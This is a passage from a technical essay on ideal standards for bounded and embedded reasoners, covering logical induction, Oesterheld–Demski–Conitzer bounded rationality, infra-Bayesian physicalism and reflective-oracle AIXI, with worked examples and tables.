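4. On each day *n*, find prices at which the firm's orders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Its total gain over all days is then less than $1.

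The last step is difficult because the firm's orders depend on the prices. Starting from any list of prices, we can raise the price of each sentence the firm wants to buy and lower the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. By definition, a trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so this adjustment is continuous too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then implies that the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing, so it can't make a profit. A computer can get close enough to such a list by trying the possible lists one at a time.

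No trader exploits these prices, because each copy's gains are limited. For example, the copy of trader 3 with a budget of $5 has a weight of 1/256. The firm gains less than $1 in total, and the other copies can lose at most $2 of its money, so this copy can add at most $3 to the firm's gains. Before weighting, it can therefore never gain more than 3 × 256 = $768. Every other copy has a limit of the same kind.

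### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs about logical inductors describe a trader who would get rich if the claim being proved were false. For example, the price of every sentence must converge, because if a price kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make 20 cents on each swing without ever owning more than one share.

The prices are also coherent in the limit, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Theorems end up at $1, contradictions at $0, and sentences that the theorem prover can neither prove nor refute strictly in between. We can use the limiting prices to predict ordinary data if we represent the data with new symbols that the axioms don't mention. The prices then give every string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the Solomonoff prior, and for any factor, however large, they give some string more than that many times its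 Solomonoff probability.

Even a simple method that prices every sentence at zero, and raises the price to $1 when a proof appears, is right about theorems in the limit. A logical inductor differs because it can learn a pattern long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but there is no general proof of this, and each run takes much longer than the last. The sentence "on input *n*, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, and the theorem prover will eventually confirm it by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however slow the runs are. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

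If there is no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. For example, if distant digits of π are unpredictable, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell shares, pay out a dollar on one in ten, and make an average of 20 cents on each.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its future prices. Roughly, conditional on its later price for φ being above 95 cents, its current price for φ is at least 95 cents. By contrast, Löb's theorem shows that a consistent proof system can't prove that everything it proves is true. Self-trust gives Emmy part of what she needs to rely on a future version of herself, but it covers only that version's beliefs, and she would also need to trust its goals.

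### A sentence about its own price

For each day *n*, we can write a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on that day is below 80 cents. If the price is 79 cents, the sentence is true and buyers make 21 cents. If the price is 81 cents, it is false and sellers make 81 cents. If a trader bought at every price below 80 cents and sold at every other price, the market could not settle at any price.

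The continuity requirement rules out this trader, because its orders jump at 80 cents. A permitted trader might buy one share at 79 cents, half a share at 79.5 cents and none at 80 cents, then start selling above that. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the requirement as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices. They also argue that a market needs a similar requirement to have accurate beliefs about itself.

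"Logical Induction" proves that the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 80 cents. The price gets so close that efficient traders can't tell whether it will be above or below 80 cents. The fraction of the sentences that turn out to be true also keeps returning to about 80%, so the price is a reasonable estimate.

If we replace 80 cents with 50, we get Putnam's contrarian program, which makes each sentence true exactly when the reasoner considers it less likely than not. A logical inductor prices these sentences at about 50 cents and loses about one bit on each, so it doesn't defeat the program. But it still meets its own standard, because no efficient trader can predict the sentences either. So a logical inductor can't run in polynomial time. If it did, a trader could compute each price in advance, see which side of 50 cents it would fall on, and make money every time.

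### How much of an ideal is it?

This is good evidence that a reasoner with limited computing power can have an exact standard and apply it to beliefs about itself. The construction also avoids part of Emmy's problem with realizability, because no trader needs a complete model of the world, whereas each of AIXI's hypotheses has to predict every percept. For example, if φ and "not φ" cost a total of 80 cents, a trader can buy both and make 20 cents without any information about what φ means.

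Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people had wanted in such a reasoner. They designed logical inductors to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is a good reason to think the criterion captures something important about reasoning. But no reasoner can have all 17. One of the properties is that a reasoner that sees a rule hold in case after case should approach certainty that it always holds. No computable process can do this for every true rule and also be coherent in the limit. A logical inductor becomes confident that a search for a contradiction in arithmetic will find none within any length of time we can compute, but never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent.

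The criterion also places no requirements on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, or on every one of the first million days. We can't always work out how long to wait for good prices, either. If a program could calculate how long the price of any provable sentence takes to get within any given distance of $1 and stay there, we could use it to decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that.

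Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and say the algorithm isn't for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do (thermodynamics gives one for the efficiency of a heat engine) and no usable estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a task.

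Many different reasoners meet the criterion, and they can settle on different final prices for most unprovable sentences. The choice of polynomial-time traders is also partly a matter of mathematical convenience. With only linear-time traders, the same method would give a less capable inductor that could run faster. Logical induction therefore doesn't define the best reasoner in the way that AIXI defines the best agent for a given prior. But the criterion is much more demanding than Pareto optimality, which every policy satisfies. For example, it rules out a reasoner that leaves the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever.

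### A limit or a way of improving?

Ngo grouped logical induction with AIXI as a study of intelligence in the limit, but Demski claims that logical induction makes rationality a matter of how one improves rather than an ideal one approaches.

The construction supports Demski. Each trader corrects a fault in the current prices without access to the final prices. The final prices can't be the whole standard, because the program that waits for proofs also ends up right about every theorem. A logical inductor is better than that program because of its prices before the proofs arrive.

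But the guarantees about improvement only describe what happens in the limit. AIXI has unlimited computing power from the start. A logical inductor uses a finite amount each day, but that amount grows without bound. If you have ten seconds to guess the trillionth digit of π, the criterion doesn't determine what you should say. Demski is right that logical induction isn't a theory of a perfect reasoner, but Ngo's concern about how much we can learn from limiting cases still applies to it.

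Wyeth, who wants to build on AIXI, doubts that logical induction will last. The lack of results about finite times is one reason to share this doubt. But mathematicians haven't abandoned the idea. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) presented logical induction, a decade after it appeared, as one answer to how a program should predict another program before it can prove what the other will do.

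### From prices to choices

Levine's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but they both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and by Löb's theorem two FairBots cooperate. A program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need to act before it finds a proof. A logical inductor could give it a probability that the opponent will cooperate, but the program would still need a rule for choosing its own move.

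Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that the obvious decision rule, taking the action with the highest expected payoff according to the inductor's prices, can fail for reasons related to the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent always takes the five, so the price of "the agent takes the ten" has fallen to a tenth of a cent. If the price of "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" is a hundredth of a cent, the ratio of the two prices implies only a 10% chance of getting $10 by taking the ten. The agent then values the ten at $1 and keeps taking the five. The correct probability is 100%, but traders have almost nothing to gain by correcting such tiny prices, because the agent never takes the ten. Occasional random actions would help, but Garrabrant didn't think a theory of rationality should require them.

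In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward for that option only. The theory replaces logical induction's traders with hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward.

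The agent has to meet two requirements. In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its record on those tests,

$$\text{record}=\sum_{\text{tests}}(\text{reward}-\text{promise}),$$

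falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a choice that leads to a contradiction for an agent who knows every logical truth. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program would choose A, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent knows it will choose, the other looks better, so an agent that takes the better option does the opposite of what it knew it would do.

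An agent that meets the criterion learns to choose A. The hypothesis "choose A and get 0.5" is always correct, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. From then on, the agent's estimates are at least 0.5, and its average reward must match them. Since B gives no reward whenever the agent chooses it, the agent must choose A in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction before each choice. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that none is shut out forever. Under one allowance they suggest, the first hypothesis on the list gets 1/*n* in round *n*, which adds up to about 14.4 over a million rounds. Suppose that hypothesis promises 0.9 for choosing B,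 but B yields no reward, and a rival bids 0.5 for A. Each win costs the first hypothesis at least 0.5, so it wins fewer than 30 of the million auctions.

The agent also learns to bet sensibly on remote digits of π, if they are as unpredictable as they seem. Given a choice between receiving the value of a binary digit and receiving a known amount, it learns to take the known amount only if that is more than 0.5. But like logical induction, the criterion only requires good behavior eventually, which is an important limitation. The agent also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, as logical inductors do.

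The criterion is also too weak in some ways. It covers only the reward for the current choice, not that choice's effect on later rewards, and it doesn't protect the agent from traps. If a hypothesis predicts a high reward for pressing a fatal button, the agent may press it to test the hypothesis. Even if every reward after that is zero, the agent still meets the criterion as long as it learns to expect zero. When two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, but they can also end up defecting almost every time.

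Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can specify how an agent should best use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for every possible problem. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by defining the ideal agent as the best program for a given machine and class of environments. Oesterheld and colleagues note that such programs are generally hard to design, whereas their own method is a general recipe for building an agent but doesn't guarantee good choices at any particular time.

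## Does infra-Bayesian physicalism give an exact standard for an agent within physics?

A logical inductor can have accurate beliefs about its own prices, but the theory of logical induction doesn't describe a world that contains the computer the inductor runs on. Kosoy and Alexander Appel have tried to define good agency for an agent whose computer is part of physics. They began with infra-Bayesianism, which they presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It is a theory of learning and decision that replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. In 2021 they used it to build infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's hypotheses describe the whole universe and the agent has to work out where it is in that universe.

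### Leaving part of the world open

Emmy is too small to hold a complete model of her world, and an incomplete model can mislead a Bayesian even about the parts it gets right. Suppose she sees a long series of 0s and 1s. The bits in even positions are easy to model, but those in odd positions come from a process too complicated for her, so both of her hypotheses are wrong about them.

| | Chance of a 1 in even positions | Chance of a 1 in odd positions |
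|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 50% |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 80% |
| The real series | 70% | 90% |

A is exactly right about the even bits, but B is much closer on the odd bits. After 100 bits of each kind, a Bayesian who started undecided will very probably favor B by more than a million to one, and will predict the even bits badly from then on. Kosoy described this kind of failure in Daniel Filan's AXRP interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

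An infra-Bayesian can replace A with the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 1s 70% of the time, whatever the odd bits are. The odd bits then can't count as evidence against this set. Averaging the distributions in the set would produce a single distribution again, and the same problem would return.

A set like this is called a credal set if it is closed and convex, which means roughly that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each option *a* by its lowest expected reward over the credal set *K*, and chooses the option for which this is highest:

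$$\text{choice}=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{P\in K}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward of }a]$$

Suppose you have a ticket that pays $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn. The urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 30 are red and at least 40 are black. Somebody offers you $40 for the ticket.

| Red balls in the urn | Value of keeping the ticket | Value of selling it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $30 | $40 |
| 45 | $45 | $40 |
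| 60 | $60 | $40 |
| Worst case | $30 | $40 |

The infra-Bayesian sells. A Bayesian who considers every number from 30 to 60 equally likely values the ticket at $45 and keeps it.

People often behave more like the infra-Bayesian. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) discusses experiments with two urns, one known to be half red and the other with an unknown mix of colors. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single probability explains this, because by symmetry a Bayesian should give red a 50% chance in both.

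Worst-case planning guarantees that the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value of its choice, as long as the real distribution is in the set. The agent doesn't need to know which distribution is real, so Emmy can use a hypothesis that describes only a small part of her world.

To handle a series of decisions, Kosoy and Appel add a constant to each distribution, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. The constant records what was at stake in possibilities the agent has since ruled out, so an agent that plans today what to do if the sun shines tomorrow will still want to do it when the sun is shining. Kosoy credits the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler with an earlier, equivalent update rule.

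### What can such an agent learn?

Realizability is especially hard to satisfy when agents of similar ability meet. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, and then Alice's assumption is false.

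The usual alternative is to assume nothing about the environment and try to do about as well as the best strategy in some class. But in the simplest version of this problem, regret grows as the square root of the number of strategies, so a class a million times larger can mean a thousand times more regret.

Kosoy and Pathak study a middle way. In each round, the learner chooses an option, and an adversary chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option. The learner then sees an outcome and receives a reward. Let *V\** be the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee per round. The regret after *T* rounds is

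$$R_T = T\,V^{*}-\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]$$

This standard is exact, but it can be lenient. If the true hypothesis is the one about the urn, *V\** is $40. An agent that sells its ticket 1,000 times has no regret, even if there were always 60 red balls and keeping the tickets would have brought in another $20,000. If a hypothesis doesn't rule out any level of reward, every agent meets the standard. But a learner with a regret bound has to meet the standard for every true hypothesis on its list, so adding a more informative true hypothesis makes the standard stricter.

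Kosoy's 2024 paper gave a learner whose regret grows as about √*T* for a large class of these problems. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to decisions with several steps, including a standard form of reinforcement learning. According to *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the learner in their proof forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does, although infra-Bayesianism and logical induction began with different problems.

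Neither paper showed that a learner could run in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found one that runs in polynomial time, for problems where the options and outcomes each form a ball and linear equations connect them. The learner keeps a region where it expects the average outcome to fall, and chooses the option with the best worst case within that region. The region starts out too small, so the learner is optimistic. If the average outcome stays inside the region, the learner gets about as much reward as it expected. If the average falls outside, the learner enlarges the region, which it needs to do only a few times. It never has to learn what the adversary could do but doesn't.

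The regret of their first version over *T* rounds grew as *T* to the power 2/3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, reduced this to about √*T*. For a million rounds, this lowers the regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can do better than √*T* in general.

Small changes to the problem make it intractable. For example, if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, finding the best option is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also found a case where planning is easy but learning is hard. An infra-Bayesian standard can therefore be exact even when no practical agent can meet it.

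All these learners are still in Alexei's position, with fixed options and a fixed channel for outcomes. Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove the boundary between agent and world.

### An agent that looks for its own code

The laws of physics don't directly specify what a camera will record. To make predictions, an agent like AIXI needs a hypothesis that also includes "bridge rules", which translate between particles and pixels. These rules are long, even if the physics is simple.

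Kosoy thinks that an agent that describes everything from its own point of view can't use Occam's razor properly. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. The robot might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. AIXI would give this hypothesis a fair amount of weight, because the exception takes very few bits to describe in terms of pixels. But it is very contrived as a law of physics, since nothing is special about one camera and one towel. Such an agent also has no natural way to use a theory like evolution, which explains how the agent came to exist.

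A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside. It is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe, over all of space and time, and the output of every program. It must cover program outputs because Emmy can't work out every calculation, and because her own decisions are outputs of a program.

The agent knows its source code, so it can ask which inputs the universe runs that code on. If the universe runs the code on the input "red room" under a hypothesis, that hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The observation channel therefore follows from the hypothesis, and the theory no longer has to assume it.

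An exact standard for an agent within physics requires an exact account of what it means for a universe to run a program. Kosoy and Appel propose that the universe runs a program if the physical world would be different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform is the mathematical operation for this test.

### One program and one physical bit

Consider a universe that consists of one bit, and a single program that outputs 0 or 1. We have no idea which it outputs, so our set contains every probability for the two outputs. Here are three hypotheses about how the bit depends on the program:

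| Hypothesis | Chance that the bit is 1 if the output is 0 | Chance that the bit is 1 if the output is 1 | Probability that the program is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit copies the output | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The bit copies it with 10% errors | 10% | 90% | At least 80% |
| The bit is a fair coin | 50% | 50% | Anything from 0% to 100% |

The bridge transform adds a third item to each combination of output and bit: the set of outputs that the physical state leaves open. The program is running if this set contains only the real output, and isn't running if the set is {0, 1}. The transform allows a combination of all three items only if the original hypothesis still allows the output and bit when the output is changed to any other in the set and the bit stays the same.

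Suppose the bit copies the output. The possibility "output 0, bit 0, not running" fails the test, because changing the output gives "output 1, bit 0", which the hypothesis rules out. The possibility "output 0, bit 0, running" passes, because its set contains only output 0, so there is no other output to change to. The program must therefore be running.

If the bit is a fair coin, both possibilities pass. The second hypothesis is a mixture of these two cases, because a bit with 10% errors behaves like one that copies the output 80% of the time and is a fair coin the other 20%. For one program with two outputs, Kosoy and Appel proved the general rule:

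$$P(\text{running})\;\ge\;\tfrac12\sum_{x}\big|P(x\mid\text{output }0)-P(x\mid\text{output }1)\big|$$

Here *x* ranges over the physical states. The right-hand side is 0 if the output makes no difference to physics and 1 if the physical state always reveals the output.

### Why one probability distribution isn't enough

Suppose we give each output a definite probability of 50%, and the bit is still a fair coin. Each of the four combinations of output and bit then has a probability of 25%. If the program weren't running, we could change every output to 1 without contradicting the hypothesis. But that change would give "output 1, bit 0" a probability of 50%, and the hypothesis allows only 25%. The program therefore counts as running, even though the bit doesn't depend on its output.

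The same happens with any single distribution, so almost every program counts as always running. The change causes no problem for a set of distributions, because the set already includes distributions in which the output is certain to be 1. The theory therefore needs infra-Bayesianism to distinguish the programs a universe runs from those it doesn't.

The agent also needs this to make choices. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the distributions in which its own program follows that policy, then calculates the worst-case expected loss, where loss is the opposite of reward. If the agent that has to choose between $5 and $10 has a hypothesis that leaves its choice open, it can evaluate taking the $10 without dividing by zero. It keeps the distributions in which it takes the $10, and it gets $10 in all of them.

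If it were certain under the hypothesis that the agent takes the five, no distribution would be left for the ten. The rule would then give the ten, like any other impossible choice, a loss of zero, which is the best possible. So the theory handles the five-and-ten problem by keeping the agent so uncertain about its own output that it doesn't even have a probability for it.

The agent also has to trust its memory, because otherwise it couldn't learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore make it responsible only for what its code does after a continuous history of real observations. If somebody runs a copy of the agent with false memories, it treats the copy's behavior as an external event.

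### Caring about computations

The agent's loss depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its code on the input "taking a nice bath". An agent that wants paperclips would need a model of physics in which paperclips are well defined, and would want the universe to run computations that amount to a world full of them.

This lets an agent care about things it never observes, which AIXI can't do directly because its reward is part of its percept. But the agent can't value a real tree above an exact simulation of one. It also can't value two identical copies of itself above one. Kosoy defends this second limit by asking whether a computer that performs each step twice, to guard against errors, contains one mind or two. The question doesn't arise in the theory because the number of identical copies has no meaning there.

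### Can running more programs make things worse?

The main objection comes from the last row of the table above. When the bit is a fair coin, the agent can't conclude that the program isn't running. In general, an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that one isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal more computations. For example, quantum fields might turn out to have smaller parts, which might be running any program.

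The agent plans for the worst case, so it has to assume that any program it dislikes is running, no matter what the agent does. Its loss then behaves as if running more programs could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

To see how it conflicts with human preferences, suppose the universe might run a happy life, a miserable life, both or neither. The second column gives one person's losses, where lower is better. The third column gives the worst-case loss for an agent that knows that certain lives are running but can't rule out others.

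| What the agent knows is running | The person's loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither life | 5 | 9 |
| The happy life | 2 | 6 |
| The miserable life | 9 | 9 |
| Both lives | 6 | 6 |

The person would rather have neither life than both, while the agent would rather have both than neither and has no reason to prevent the miserable life if it is the only one. More generally, the destruction of the whole universe is the worst outcome for a physicalist agent, and for a selfish one, nothing is worse than its own death. Creating a separate new world can never be bad for a physicalist agent.

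Kosoy told AXRP that the principle was "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. When a reader asked how it could apply to people, who easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know". Kosoy and Appel listed four possibilities, roughly in order of plausibility:

1. A perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. They evolved to treat their own point of view as special.
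2. Something is wrong with the theory.
3. An agent can never be sure that death is the end, so a preference for death over suffering may really be a belief about what follows death.
4. We should accept the principle and its odd consequences.

They also argued that an AI that obeyed the principle would usually do what its user wanted, and would go wrong mainly if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. Even if they are right about how the AI would behave, that doesn't make the principle any more plausible as part of an ideal. Rationality isn't supposed to determine which goals an agent has, but this standard rules out a goal as ordinary as reducing suffering.

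### A version without the principle

Kosoy later found a way to remove the principle. *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism*, from 2025, develops the resulting version in detail. The new "conservative" bridge transform takes the possibilities that pass the original test and keeps only those in which as little as possible is running. A program then runs only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. If the bit is set by a fair coin flip and we know nothing about the program's output, it isn't running. An agent can now prefer that a miserable life not run, and a selfish agent with several different futures no longer has to care only about the best one.

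A drawback of the conservative transform is that learning more can add possibilities that the agent had ruled out. Suppose there is only one possible physical state, and one program that outputs 1 or 2. If we know nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If we then prove that the output is 1, the program counts as running, although nothing physical has changed. With the original transform, a narrower belief never adds possibilities. In this example, that transform allows for the program to be running even before the proof.

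Kosoy thinks the old principle still describes a limit on learning, which is that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. The new transform gives agents more natural preferences, but their confidence that a program isn't running comes from the definition, not from evidence.

### A score with no top

Kosoy and Appel's theory includes an exact measure of intelligence. It compares an agent with policies drawn at random from some fixed distribution:

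$$\text{intelligence}=-\log P(\text{a random policy has a loss no higher than the agent's})$$

If we use logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 when only one random policy in 1,024 can match it. Kosoy and Appel conjectured that scores can be arbitrarily high, but saw no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI with an infinite score. The measure isn't defined for AIXI itself, which is uncomputable and so has no source code to look for. The theory could therefore measure exactly how well an agent does even if there is no best agent.

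The score also depends on the prior, the loss function and the distribution of random policies. Kosoy expected the prior to favor simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, but the original theory didn't define a prior. It also covered only a limited lifetime and finitely many programs and physical states.

Within those limits, Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform always exists and leaves the original beliefs about physics and programs unchanged. They also tested the theory on worlds that have a boundary between agent and environment. If nothing else in such a world simulates the agent, every policy gets the same loss as in the dualistic theory. This is good evidence that physicalism extends the dualistic theory instead of contradicting it.

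*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to actual physics but calls it "still somewhat tentative". In Kosoy's version, the universe measures every quantity at once. Each measurement has the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis does not specify the correlations between them. At the time of the AXRP interview, Kosoy believed that this reproduces the normal predictions of quantum mechanics but had only sketched a proof.

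Nobody has yet proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent. The bounds from 2024 to 2026 all concern agents with fixed channels. Kosoy expected to be able to prove at least a simple bound for the case where the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, without losing anything by running it. The agent should then do about as well as if it had known from the start. According to *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism*, the missing connection to learning theory is now the biggest gap in the theory. So far, infra-Bayesian physicalism shows that someone can write down an exact standard without giving the agent a privileged channel, but not that an agent can learn to do well by that standard.

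### Learning mathematics instead of physics

In a later note, Kosoy proposed a candidate for the final standard that agents should meet, with mathematics as the target for learning instead of the physical universe. An agent can't in general learn which physical universe it is in, because some experiments are traps that do lasting harm. But with enough computing power it can learn about mathematics, at least the part that programs can compute, because running a calculation usually does no such harm.

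If Emmy faces two buttons and her first press decides everything, she can't learn by trying them. But she may have beliefs about how the buttons work, with consequences that are hard to calculate. She can then run simulations until she knows which button is better according to those beliefs.

Kosoy divides an agent within physics into three parts. A simulator runs calculations. A learner chooses which calculations to run, then writes a program for a controller, which acts in the real world. The standard requires the learner's regret to shrink towards zero as computing power grows. An agent that met it would come close to the best plan given its prior beliefs about physics.

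The proposal is a sensible response to traps, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a prior. If Emmy's beliefs about the buttons are wrong, she will press the wrong one however carefully she calculates. The standard also ignores the side effects of calculations. They can waste electricity, for example, and a detailed simulation of suffering might itself be suffering. Like a logical inductor's guarantees, the standard applies only in the limit.

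Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism", partly because under it a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about mathematics, which could count as a rejection of physicalism. Kosoy has also called it a best guess about the type of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge to. This conjecture goes well beyond the claim that an exact standard exists, since most people who accept an ideal don't predict that everyone will end up following it.

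People may not be physicalist agents. If they aren't, an AI that models its user as one could misunderstand what the user wants. Kosoy has therefore suggested a variant in which the AI treats the user's point of view, but not its own, as privileged.

Kosoy and Appel's analysis also suggests that convergence could be slow. Translating a physicalist's beliefs into a dualist's terms requires the agent's source code, which must be long if the agent is highly intelligent by the measure that uses the Solomonoff prior. A dualist this intelligent therefore gives physicalism a tiny prior probability and needs a great deal of data to accept it. An intelligent physicalist would be just as reluctant to become a dualist.

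## Can AIXI be repaired without giving up its framework?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism drops AIXI's privileged point of view and replaces its probabilities with sets of probabilities. A more conservative line of work keeps Bayesian updating, reward and the cycle of actions and percepts, and changes only which worlds the agent considers. It started from a problem about agents that try to predict each other.

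### The grain of truth problem

When two AIXI agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment. No program can compute what an AIXI agent does, so each agent's true environment is missing from its hypotheses. The agents' predictions are therefore not guaranteed to become accurate.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same known game repeatedly, see each other's moves, and respond as well as they can given their beliefs about each other's strategies. They showed that if each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone.

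A list of strategies that meets this condition is hard to find, because it has to contain the best responses to beliefs about the list itself. If we add the first player's best strategy to the second player's list, the second player's beliefs change, and its best strategy may change to one that isn't on the first player's list. If we add that one too, the first player's best strategy may change again.

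Some small lists of strategies include a best response to any belief about which strategy on the list the opponent is using. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which every strategy on the list cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. If "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the list no longer always includes a best response. An agent as general as AIXI needs a list of every computable strategy.

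### An oracle that answers at random

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved the problem with a reflective oracle. A question to the oracle names a program *T* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *T* prints a 1 with a probability above *p*. The program *T* may consult the same oracle. The oracle has to follow these rules:

$$\text{answer}=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } P(T\text{ prints }1)>p\\ \text{no} & \text{if } P(T\text{ prints }0)>1-p\\ \text{either, possibly at random} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

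The game of matching pennies shows why the oracle must sometimes answer at random. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that query the oracle about whether the other is more likely than not to show heads. The matcher then shows the side predicted for its opponent, and the mismatcher shows the opposite of the side predicted for its opponent.

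| Oracle's answer about the mismatcher | Matcher shows | Oracle's answer about the matcher | Mismatcher shows | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Heads | Always yes | Tails | No |
| Always no | Tails | Always no | Heads | No |
| Yes half the time | Heads half the time | Yes half the time | Heads half the time | Yes |

Neither player can favor heads or tails even slightly. If the matcher showed heads 51% of the time, the oracle would always have to answer yes about the matcher. The mismatcher would then always show tails, so the oracle would always have to answer no about the mismatcher, and the matcher would never show heads, which contradicts the 51%. The only consistent result is that both players show heads exactly half the time, which is also the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

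The oracle also has some freedom with programs that may run forever. If a program prints 1 with a probability of 30%, prints 0 with a probability of 50% and otherwise prints nothing, the oracle can treat the chance that it prints 1 as any number from 30% to 50%. Nobody could use the oracle to find out whether a program ever stops, because the oracle is free to answer "yes" or "no" about a program that never prints anything.

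No program can be a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one. In round *k*, it chooses answers to the first *k* questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether the answers have broken a rule. Then it tries to extend them to one more question with finer rounding, and if no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Because a reflective oracle exists, the search can always continue, and every answer eventually settles, though we can't tell when.

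### Reflective AIXI

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI used such an oracle to define reflective AIXI. The agent's hypotheses are all the programs that can consult the oracle, and the agent can consult it too.

To choose between two actions, the agent first needs their expected rewards, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Approximating these isn't enough, because no finite number of decimal places can show that two values are exactly equal. The agent therefore describes a program that prints a 1 with probability

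$$\tfrac12\big(1+V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If left is worth 0.8 and right 0.6, the probability is 60%, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent presses left. If the two are worth the same, the probability is exactly 50% and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

This makes the agent itself a program that consults the oracle. Ordinary AIXI is more powerful than every world it considers, but reflective AIXI considers worlds that contain what *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls "other Bayesian agents of equal power".

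Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. If we choose an oracle that a program can approximate, a program can make guesses about reflective AIXI's behavior that converge to the truth. Reflective AIXI therefore meets Leike and Hutter's standard for an ideal agent, unlike AIXI as first defined for an infinite lifetime.

### Do these agents learn to play well?

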